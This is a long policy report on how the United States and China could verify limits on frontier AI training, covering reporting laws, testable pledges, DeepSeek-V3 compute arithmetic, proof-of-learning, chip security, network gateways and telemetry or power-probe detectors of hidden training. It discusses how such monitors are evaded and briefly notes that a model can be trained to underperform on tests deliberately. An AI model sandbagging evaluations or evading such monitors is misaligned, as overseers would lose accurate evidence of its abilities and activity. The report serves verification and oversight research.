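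California's law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require an independent audit of what developers report, so it relies more on the fear that employees will expose violations than on inspection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies of similar size. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Neither law requires a company to announce a training run before it begins.

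### China's filings

China's reporting rules apply to services that companies offer to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which require providers to file within ten working days of starting the service. Providers must state the service's name, its field of use and the type of algorithm, and attach a self-assessment.

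In practice, the regulator also expects a review before a chatbot or similar product launches. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The tests largely concern what the model might tell the public, including about politics. These rules set no threshold based on the number of training operations, so a small model with a popular chatbot needs a filing, while a much larger model without public users does not.

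Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets officials inspect providers. A provider under inspection must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and give technical help. On paper, this goes further than anything in California's law. But officials must keep what they learn confidential, so Washington would see only the names of registered services, which the regulator publishes.

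The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A state laboratory could train a model with 10²⁶ operations for the government's own use without having to file anything under them.

### The White House accord and evaluators inside laboratories

American companies have also made voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

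These commitments concern how a company supervises itself. An auditor could confirm that a company has proper controls without anyone outside learning which models it is training. A company that left the accord would break a public promise but face no legal penalty.

Third-party evaluators working inside the laboratories could produce much better evidence. Dario Amodei called for them in his essay of 12 September, which Chinese officials and newspapers attacked. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

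An official who reads filings can question only what the company wrote down. An on-site evaluator could notice a large unreported run if the company grants access to the system that assigns jobs to chips, but an evaluator who can only query finished models would miss it. Evaluators would also be of no use to a foreign government if they could report problems only to the company's management.

Beijing would probably also ask who the evaluators are. An American organisation working in the laboratory with the company's permission is more independent than the company itself, but Chinese officials may doubt that it would expose something Washington wanted hidden. They might find evaluators from a third country easier to believe, although the company and the US government would then have to let foreigners see valuable secrets.

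### Who receives the reports

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Threshold | Plans or past activity | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Each government to the other | "Serious" incident, not publicly defined | Past incidents | Nobody, as far as either has announced |
| EU AI Act | Developers selling in the EU, to the Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs that have passed the threshold or are known to be going to | The Commission, through documents and model evaluations |
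| US order of 2023 (revoked) and draft rule of 2024 (never final) | Developers and cluster owners, to the Commerce Department | 10²⁶ operations per run; 10²⁰ a second per cluster in the draft | Both; six months ahead in the draft | The department, mainly through questions |
| California | Developers, to a state office | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for some duties | Incidents and current risks | No required audit; fines for violations |
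| New York, from 2027 | Large developers, to the state | Similar to California's | Incidents | A new state office |
| China's filing rules | Providers of public services, to the internet regulator | Ability to influence public opinion; no compute figure | Services at or before launch | The regulator, through reviews and inspections |
| White House accord | Companies, to their boards and auditors | The six signatories | Internal controls | An external auditor, without legal force |

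Most of these reports go to an authority in the developer's own country. To rely on one, a rival must believe that the company told the truth, that the authority would have noticed if it had not, and that the government would pass on what it knew. Suppose Beijing gives each of these an independent 90% chance for a report filed in the United States. It can then be about 73% confident that all three hold. If it sees only a 50% chance that Washington would pass on what it knew, its confidence drops to about 40%, however good the company's records are.

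Domestic reporting still makes some kinds of deception harder. A company that hides a training run from its regulator has to keep its engineers quiet and risks a fine, and a government that receives regular reports is less likely to make a false promise out of ignorance. These safeguards work against a company that deceives its government, but they are much weaker when the government is part of the deception, since it can decide not to investigate or not to publish what it finds. California's government is at least separate from the White House, but a project run by the federal government itself would not have to report to the state.

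The European notice avoids the problem of developers reporting to their own government, because it goes to the Commission, which is neither American nor Chinese. No international body has a similar role worldwide, and one with American support is unlikely. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA).

A state can train a secret model for its own armed forces, the project a rival would fear most, without having to report it under any of these laws. The EU requires no notice if nobody sells the model in Europe, California requires no report if the federal government runs it, and China requires no filing if the public cannot use it. Even if every company met every duty in the table, the reports would give an incomplete account of a country's AI development.

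A government could offer its rival copies of the reports that companies file on commercial training. The abandoned American rule would have created a dated record of each planned run above 10²⁶ operations, which is close to what the rival in the running example needs. The laws in force in California and China do not require companies to create such a record, so neither government could hand one over without first asking companies for more information.

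## Turning a declaration into a claim that can be tested

If Washington and Beijing exchanged copies of company filings, each would still have to work out which observations would prove a filing wrong, and that depends on how the other side worded its promise. Almost nothing that a satellite, an inspector or an engineer could observe would contradict "We will develop AI responsibly," whereas "No company will start a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations this year" rules out a physical event.

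### A vague pledge and a precise one

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected institutions access to its model Mythos, and opened it to the wider public only after adding guardrails. The company presented this as responsible stewardship. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, writes that it was also claiming the moral high ground. Dong and Anthropic could agree on every fact about the release and still disagree about whether it was responsible, because they have no agreed test for what counts as responsible.

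To make a pledge testable, a government has to replace vague adverbs with specific actions. Baker and colleagues suggest several, such as testing the largest models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals during training, or halting work on a model while its risks are unmanageable. Amodo gives a narrower example, the claim that the model running on a particular set of chips is a specific model that has passed certain tests.

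| Pledge | What the state would have to declare | What would contradict the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| "We will develop AI responsibly" | Whatever it chooses to mention | No single observation |
| "We will release no large model that has not passed the agreed tests" | Each large model, the tests and the results | A released model that failed or skipped a test, or that differs from the version tested |
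| "No company will start a run above 10²⁶ operations this year" | Every large cluster and its owner; for each large run, the start date, chips, duration, utilisation, model size and amount of training data | One run above the limit that started during the year |

A data centre missing from the list would show that the declaration is incomplete and give reason for suspicion, but the state would have broken its promise only if a forbidden run took place there.

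Even the precise pledge has gaps. It permits a run above the limit if the run started on the last day of the previous year. It mentions companies, so a military laboratory could ignore it. It also assumes that everyone knows what counts as one run, which is getting harder to define. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They ask whether ten models of 10²⁵ operations each, combined into a single system, should count as 10²⁶. For practicality, they would count only the largest component by default, but they recognise that a developer could hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They also warn that some developers may move to continuous training, which has no clear start or end.

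A loophole of this kind in the European law spares a company some paperwork, but in a limit between rival states it could let one side gain a secret lead. The two governments would therefore need tighter wording, such as "During 2027, nobody under our jurisdiction, public or private, will use more than 10²⁶ operations, on chips anywhere, to adjust the weights of any one model, including operations spent on earlier versions of it." This wording is clumsy, but a verifier would know which operations to count.

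### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a declaration can be correct without being complete. Before 1991 the IAEA mostly visited the sites a state had declared and checked that the nuclear material there matched the state's accounts. After the Gulf War its inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting regularly. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. During the 1990s the agency came to treat completeness as part of its job, and from 1997 it asked states to accept a protocol giving inspectors more information and wider access.

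In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later adapted the IAEA's framework to AI with his colleagues, reviewed three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI to levels they had managed with nuclear weapons if they developed secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and built an incomplete system early. They could then close the system's gaps quickly once the political will existed.

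The analogy is weaker in one respect, because an AI verifier who arrives late has much less to examine. The North Korean samples were informative because plutonium keeps traces of when someone separated it. A chip that finished a secret training run last month looks the same as one that spent the month answering customers' questions, unless somebody recorded what it did at the time.

### Four checks

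Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four checks. Here they are for the government that listed five data centres and promised no run above 10²⁶ operations:

1. **Declared uses are as described.** The government says one site trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The verifier checks that it really trained that model in that way.
2. **Declared uses obey the rule.** A company might honestly report chips, dates and utilisation that add up to 2 × 10²⁶, and hope that nobody does the multiplication.
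3. **Known data centres have no unreported use.** A site that says it only serves customers might also be training a model.
4. **No hidden data centres exist.** The verifier looks for large clusters missing from the list, including an extra cluster inside a building that is on it.

The first check tests correctness, and the last two test completeness. The second is necessary because a correct and complete declaration can still disclose a violation.

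If all four claims are true, the state cannot have broken the rule with large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. They note one exception. A state could do 6 × 10²⁵ operations of unreported work at known sites and another 6 × 10²⁵ at a hidden one. Each amount is below the limit, but the total would exceed it if both went into the same model. They propose setting a lower threshold for each check, for instance half the overall limit.

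The scheme is only as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will do it where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose the four checks would catch a violation 95%, 95%, 90% and 40% of the time, with hidden data centres the hardest to find. A cheating state would build a hidden data centre and face a 40% risk of being caught, which better instruments at the five known sites would not change. In the earlier example of a penalty of 40 units and a gain of 30, the rival had to detect more than three in four violations to learn anything from a promise, so this scheme would fail. But a secret data centre is far more expensive than a false log entry, so some governments might accept a higher risk of detection to avoid building one.

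Some claims need fewer checks. If the government claims only that it trained a particular model at a particular site, the verifier can confirm that without searching the rest of the country.

### Why absence is harder to prove

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, lists the greater difficulty of proving negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements, though it still presents such verification as potentially workable. A developer that says it trained a certain model can produce the model, the data and the records, and a verifier can repeat part of the work to see whether the results match. But if the developer also says it trained nothing else, it has nothing comparable to show. One forbidden training run would disprove that claim, but inspectors who find no violation at one site learn little about other sites, or about the same site a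 month later.

A verifier can treat part of this problem as accounting. It works out how much computing the known chips could have done and asks the operator to explain almost all of it, rather than looking for a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation, the 15,000 chips from the earlier example would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips, the verifier must account for at least 2.8 × 10²⁶, or about 74% of the total.

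The larger a country's industry, the larger the share of its computing work the verifier must account for. Five such sites would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations. Since developers may learn to spread one run across several sites, the verifier would have to account for about 95% of the operations at all five combined. A measurement error of 10% would be large enough to hide a forbidden run. The United States and China have far more chips, so even a small percentage error could hide one. The calculation covers only the chips the verifier knows about.

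Proving a negative is also a greater burden for an honest state, because it has to open places where nothing is happening. It may keep an inspector out of a military building for reasons unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, verifiers could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. An AI agreement could adopt the same presumption, which would make secrecy riskier both for states that cheat and for states with unrelated secrets.

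### Three kinds of evidence

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the United States and China could turn governance goals into concrete claims and check them. It discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Proposals from other researchers help to show what evidence for each approach could look like.

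Oversight relies on people who have access to the work. An auditor could read a company's training records, or an employee could report a training run that the records omit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its mechanisms, so that employees can credibly attest to their employers' claims. People can notice things that nobody thought to measure, but the rival has to trust them or the access they were given.

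A cryptographic proof requires less trust in people. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result. The other party can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. A company could in principle use this to show that every run in its log stayed below 10²⁶ operations, without revealing anything else about the runs. But the proof would cover only the runs in the log, so it would not show that the log was complete. If the company had left out a run above the limit, the check would still pass.

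Infrastructure evidence comes from the chips or from the networks and power supplies around them. It can show work that is missing from a log, if the verifier has devices at the right site. On its own, it may reveal little about whose work it was or what the resulting model can do.

Suppose a government wants to show that one of its sites was used only to serve customers in March. Sensors could measure how much work the chips did, a cryptographic proof could show that the logged requests explain that amount of work, and an inspector could confirm that nobody had bypassed the sensors. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. Their paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a vocabulary, though neither government has adopted it.

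### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues wrote for a regulator that can demand documents from companies, which a rival state cannot do. But they faced the same two dangers. A developer may understate the size of a run or not report it at all.

To catch understatement, they would ask for two estimates of the compute used in the same training run, one based on the chips and one based on the model. Sevilla and colleagues describe both methods. For a language model, the second estimate is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights, and a parameter is active if the model uses it for a given piece of text. Tokens are the word fragments that developers divide training text into.

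Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold may be enough to spot a careless or clumsy company, but it is too coarse for a limit between rival states, since a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations reported as 9 × 10²⁵ would be within the normal margin.

A regulator could add a third estimate from electricity. The 15,000 chips in the earlier example, with their supporting hardware, would use about 46 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, excluding cooling. If the developer's energy report showed 90 gigawatt-hours, the chips probably ran for about twice as long as declared. But all three estimates could rest on the developer's own numbers, and Erben and colleagues say that comparing them cannot detect fraudulent reporting. To detect fraud, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access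 to the hardware.

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are another source. A cloud company already knows from billing how many chips a customer had, for how long and how they were connected, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could have used for training. This works badly if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or if the developer splits a run among several providers. It also works badly for the EU, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

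The study suggests looking for unreported runs by identifying everyone who could have carried one out. Cloud companies would identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify account holders to prevent money laundering. Regulators would keep a map of large clusters, using company announcements, compulsory reports from owners and chip sellers, and, as a last resort, satellite images and other intelligence.

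The United States and China could each test the other's published models without permission, even though neither could order the other's cloud providers, such as Alibaba or Amazon, to name their customers. Erben and colleagues mention that a model's test scores give a rough idea of how much computing went into training it, because performance improves fairly predictably with scale. A high score from a model with a small declared training run would call for an explanation.

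The study also recommends that developers report in the two weeks before training. By then they have usually chosen and committed the chips, and they have a good idea of the utilisation, the shortest and longest likely durations, and the finishing date.

### A real declaration: DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3 with unusually complete figures. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and said the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s. NVIDIA made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with American export rules.

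The size of the run follows from the model:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The declared hours come to about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by this figure gives the average speed of each chip:

(3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (1.0 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of an H100 at close to 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. An H800 is about as fast at this arithmetic. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work and longer formats for the rest. Its utilisation was therefore about 33% measured against the 16-bit peak and 16% against the 8-bit peak. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the usual range for training language models. The declared figures are plausible, though 16% is slightly below that range, which is unsurprising for chips with slow connections.

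Two other figures also fit. DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), repeats that the company used 2,048 H800s. That many chips would take about 57 days to accumulate 2.788 million chip-hours, which is close to the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider normal. *How DeepSeek Did It*, a summary of the later paper, gives 250 billion operations per token, whereas the simple formula gives 222 billion. The higher figure raises the 16-bit utilisation to about 37%. The formula should give a somewhat lower figure because it leaves out the operations that relate each word to the others in a text.

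The calculation could have exposed a very large understatement of the hours. If DeepSeek had declared a tenth of the hours it did, each chip would have had to perform 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, well above its peak speed in either format. But if it had declared half the hours, each chip would have had to run at 33% of its 8-bit peak, which is possible.

A careful deceiver would pass the test even more easily. If a company halved both the number of tokens and the number of hours it declared, the implied speed would stay the same and the declaration would look as plausible as an honest one. The test can therefore show that a company's numbers are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. A second paper by the same company adds little, because the figure of 2,048 chips comes from the same source both times.

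### What the DeepSeek figures leave out

DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It stated in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but some readers took it as the whole cost of developing the model. The declaration gave no figures for the excluded work, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the experiments took a tenth as much computing as the final run or ten times as much.

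DeepSeek's declaration about the V3 run also leaves out what other chips the company had. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, some of them slower versions, and that investment in chips came to more than $500 million. DeepSeek shares resources with High-Flyer, the firm that funded it. If the estimate is right, the V3 run used only about 4% of the chips. That would not make the declaration false, since DeepSeek claimed to describe one run and not its whole stock. But a verifier who wanted to know whether DeepSeek had trained anything larger would have to account for the other 96%, which the published figures don't cover.

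The calculation also doesn't show where the training data came from. A token takes the same six operations per active parameter whether it comes from a web page or from another company's model. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else paid for.

On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract output from American models without permission, according to Lim and Kok. Moonshot AI and Alibaba were also among those accused. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and China called the accusation "groundless". Lim and Kok do not link the accusation to V3, and it would not change the arithmetic above if true. To determine whether it is true, an investigator would need evidence such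 as the American companies' records of who queried their models, or DeepSeek's training data.

Distillation would also make a model's scores a less reliable guide to the size of its training run. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs may perform better than its own training run would suggest. A verifier might then suspect a hidden run when there was only distillation, or accept distillation as the explanation for scores that came from a hidden run.

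### Obeying the limit while capability grows

A state could pass all four checks and still develop the abilities its rival fears. The limit counts operations because people can measure them, but they are only a stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart say an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. They use a threshold on operations because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify such a rule.

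Erben and colleagues report that the link between the size of the main training run and a model's abilities has weakened. Developers can improve a model after that run or let it use more computing on each answer, and neither the training figure nor a limit on it covers the computing used to answer. Better methods also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability, and the study cites DeepSeek-V3 as a recent example. Its training run was about a thirtieth of the pledge's limit. If such improvements halved the operations needed every year, a permitted run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations at the end of the pledge would achieve as much as a forbidden run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ at the start.

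Erben and colleagues still defend thresholds as a way to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and European law lets the Commission designate smaller models on other grounds. A promise only to stay below 10²⁶ operations provides no similar way to cover smaller models. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can indefinitely prevent a particular ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to understand the newest systems early enough to prepare defences, and suggest that states needing more time could also restrict chip production or experiments on algorithms that require a lot of computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check limits on research itself. It acknowledges that studying this problem could guide evaders, but judges that the benefits outweigh the risk.

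The two governments could instead combine the limit with tests of what each large model can do. Without such tests, a state could spend the year training a series of increasingly dangerous models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, and its rival's inspectors would have to report that it had kept its promise. Tests measure abilities more directly than the limit does, but developers can run them only once a model exists. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer can train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose, and may submit a different version from the one it uses.

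## Checking the reported use of known data centres

At each of the five declared data centres, the verifier has to check that the declared work ran and that the chips did nothing else. The operator can help show that the work ran by handing over records. To check that the chips did nothing else, the verifier needs evidence other than the operator's own records, such as measurements from the network or the power supply. Baker and colleagues would use both records and measurements, because sensors alone cannot confirm that a declared run took place as described.

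### Re-running the records

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to show that a model came out of a particular training process. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes their method and the version Shavit later designed for regulators. Put together, the steps are:

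1. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals and notes which data it used in between.
2. A program computes a hash of each snapshot, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the file, and the verifier receives the hashes.
3. Later, the verifier picks some intervals at random, loads the snapshot from the start of each, and repeats the training with the recorded data.
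4. If the result matches the next snapshot, that part of the record is probably genuine.

In Shavit's version, the chips' firmware saves the snapshots, and inspectors examine only a sample of chips. He judged cryptographic proofs too slow for runs of this size and suggested that both sides agree on a neutral cluster where they could repeat the work.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. Cankaya and colleagues give a formula for spot checks on network records that applies here too:

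**chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of samples)**

Suppose the operator declares a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, this would take the 15,000 chips of the earlier example about 48 days, and hourly snapshots would divide it into roughly 1,150 intervals. If the operator had invented a tenth of the intervals, a verifier who re-ran 30 at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one invented interval. Re-running those 30 would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips about 19 days. To catch an operator who had invented only 1%, the verifier would have to re-run about 300 intervals, a quarter of the whole run. But 1% of this run is only 5 × 10²³ operations, which hardly matters under a limit of 10²⁶.

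The comparison in step 4 is complicated by the fact that a re-run often gives slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator can exploit this tolerance. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is already reproducible to the last digit with many common programs, as long as the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They add that DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that achieves this in a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed.

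Later work is less encouraging about deliberate fraud. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to produce convincing records of results it never computed, which could account for chip time that really went to something else. Choi and colleagues proposed extra tests against such records in 2023, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved. Cryptography has not removed it either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a finding by Gong and colleagues that an operator can pass one kind of cryptographic proof of inference using little computation, by running a "hollow" model.

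Even a flawless re-run, like a cryptographic proof, covers only the runs in the log. The verifier must also trust the cluster that repeats the work and receive the hashes during training, so that the operator can't fabricate a more favourable record afterwards. In Shavit's design, the verifier must also trust the firmware that takes the snapshots. Ansari classes proof-of-learning and its successors as technically plausible methods that lack a working prototype.

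### Security features built into the chip

Firmware that takes snapshots is useful only if the chip's owner can't tamper with it. Chip makers already offer some protection of this kind, because customers who rent chips don't want the cloud company to read their data. NVIDIA fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. The chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature before running it (secure boot), and can issue a signed report on its own state (attestation).

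Baker and colleagues describe how a treaty could build on this. A chip would sign a certificate naming the code and data that produced a model. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. Ensuring that no certificates are missing is harder, because secure boot would have to stop the operator from deleting one or running work without one. If engineers managed that, the verifier could use the certificates to settle both questions with less guesswork than any outside measurement would involve.

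A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters, but they were designed to find faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. James Petrie, a chip security researcher, has designed small security blocks that each hold a usage allowance, which shrinks as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a guarded processor between the chip and everything connected to it, but nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

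These mechanisms would not be ready in time for a limit in 2027. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work began at the end of 2026, that point would come some time between 2032 and 2034. The existing protections also have a gap that matters for large runs. According to Ansari's account of April 2026, they did not yet cover a job spread over several AI chips, although NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would.

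The security record of such features is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and AMD's products for protecting data and verifying software. Manufacturers can sometimes fix flaws in firmware, but usually not in the silicon. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

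In checks between the United States and China, the verifier would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Each government might suspect hidden functions in chips designed in the other country. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when someone has interfered with them, and Ansari argues that this standard suits AI chips better than requiring hardware nobody can break into.

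### Fingerprinting the traffic

Baker and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with on-chip features to using the same chip to do the work and to check it. A chip maker that wants better security may have to accept a slower product or a later release. A separate device avoids this trade-off, and a verifier could add it to chips already in service. One candidate is a network tap, which copies data as it passes along a cable. Baker and colleagues would place taps between servers or racks and compare a random sample of the traffic with what the declared work should produce.

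Cankaya and colleagues moved the tap to the edge of the data centre in their design of June 2026, which they call the Secure Gateway Device. All traffic between the chips and the outside world has to pass through it. For a site that claims only to serve customers, the check would run as follows:

1. A customer's question arrives, and the data centre removes the encryption that protected it on the way.
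2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as unused fields in the header, and evens out the timing. Where it needs random values, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only those to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
4. The reply leaves through the same gateway and goes through the same steps.
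5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes. The operator has to supply contents that match them to a secure facility, which runs the declared model on the same question and compares the answers.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out of the building unnoticed, since traffic that no declared work can explain would fail the comparison. It does not stop the run itself. Some secret work might be valuable even if only a short answer left the building, so Cankaya and colleagues want other measures alongside the gateway, including taps inside the cluster and an account of how heavily the operator used the chips. They leave the problem of hidden messages sent into the data centre to future work.

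The design's main attraction is that the two sides do not need a processor they both trust. Passive glass splitters divide the light in the fibres, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to alter it. The operator can confirm that only hashes leave for the verifier, which helps protect the operator's secrets. The verifier must be sure that data can leave only through the gateway. An unrecorded cable, a radio transmitter or an employee with a disk would defeat the design, so the verifier also needs guards and cameras, or some other control over the building.

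Cankaya and colleagues also calculated how much data an operator could still smuggle out through the gateway. The largest leak arises because a verifier who re-runs the work may accept small differences between the original answer and its own, which lets the operator hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could send about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. By the same arithmetic, the 15,000 chips of the running example would need about a month. These are worst cases, in which every chip works at full capacity and the operator controls all the answers. Exactly reproducible inference would close most of the leak, so the software from DeepSeek and others matters for this method as well.

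Nobody has yet shown that the whole gateway works. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

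### Reading the chip's own sensors

A chip uses electricity and gives off heat regardless of what its operator writes in the log. Training uses more energy per token than inference because it includes a backward pass. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether programs for recognising training would still work against deliberate evasion. Several experiments have since tested this.

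Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors that NVIDIA builds into its chips. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. None of these readings reveals the model or the data. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included ordinary training, chatbots, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a program to distinguish training runs from all the others.

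The program was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. When the researchers withheld all data from one type of chip and tested the program on that type, accuracy was still above 99%, so a verifier might not need to start again with each new chip. If a site used all 15,000 of its chips to serve customers, as it had declared, the program would still flag about 460 of them at any moment. The verifier would have to watch whether the same chips stayed flagged.

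Rahman and Tajdari then played both sides for five rounds, disguising training in 20 families of ways and improving the detector after each round. The results depended on what each side knew:

- Once the detector had seen a disguise, it recognised all later uses of it.
- Against disguises it had not seen, it was right 95.2% of the time on average.
- When the evader had studied the inner workings of the current detector, up to 94% of the disguised training went undetected.
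- After another round of improvement, detection of unfamiliar disguises by such a well-informed evader was between 43% and 87%.

Disguised training was much easier to detect when it ran on several chips at once, with detection rates of at least 99.6% for groups of up to eight chips. This helps the verifier because a training run near the limit needs thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the disguises that still work would cost too much at the scale of a leading developer.

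All of these rates assume that nobody has falsified the readings, which reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that are needed: a tamper-proof way to read the sensors, a signature on the data, and proof that the monitoring program is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues say the tamper-resistant hardware and firmware for this don't yet exist. If a state ran the data centre itself, telemetry would therefore bring back the problems of on-chip security. Telemetry is more useful when a cloud company checks its own customers, because a customer who rents chips can't rewrite the host's readings, but a rival government would then have to trust the cloud company.

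### A probe on the power cable

An outside sensor does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and took 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings with 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their program first classifies the work as AI or non-AI, then classifies AI work as training or inference.

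The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Training was recognisable mainly by a noticeable drop in power when the chip updates the weights. The expensive sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% with only one sample in 256.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, in a further 680 recordings. A detector trained without any disguised examples caught between 30% and 100% of the training, depending on the method and the model. They then trained it on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but 48% to 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule raised the rate for the hardest to at least 98%. They wrote the rule after seeing what the detector had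 missed, so it might do less well against a new disguise.

Disguise reduced training speed by between 28% and 69% in the four models for which the slowdown was measured. A 100-day run would take between about 139 and 326 days. Within a one-year limit, that delay could remove much of the advantage of cheating.

The experiment used a single chip, so it provides little evidence about other hardware. The models had at most 21 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. During the recorded inference, the models only processed text, whereas a chatbot's chips also generate replies one token at a time, which may produce different probe readings.

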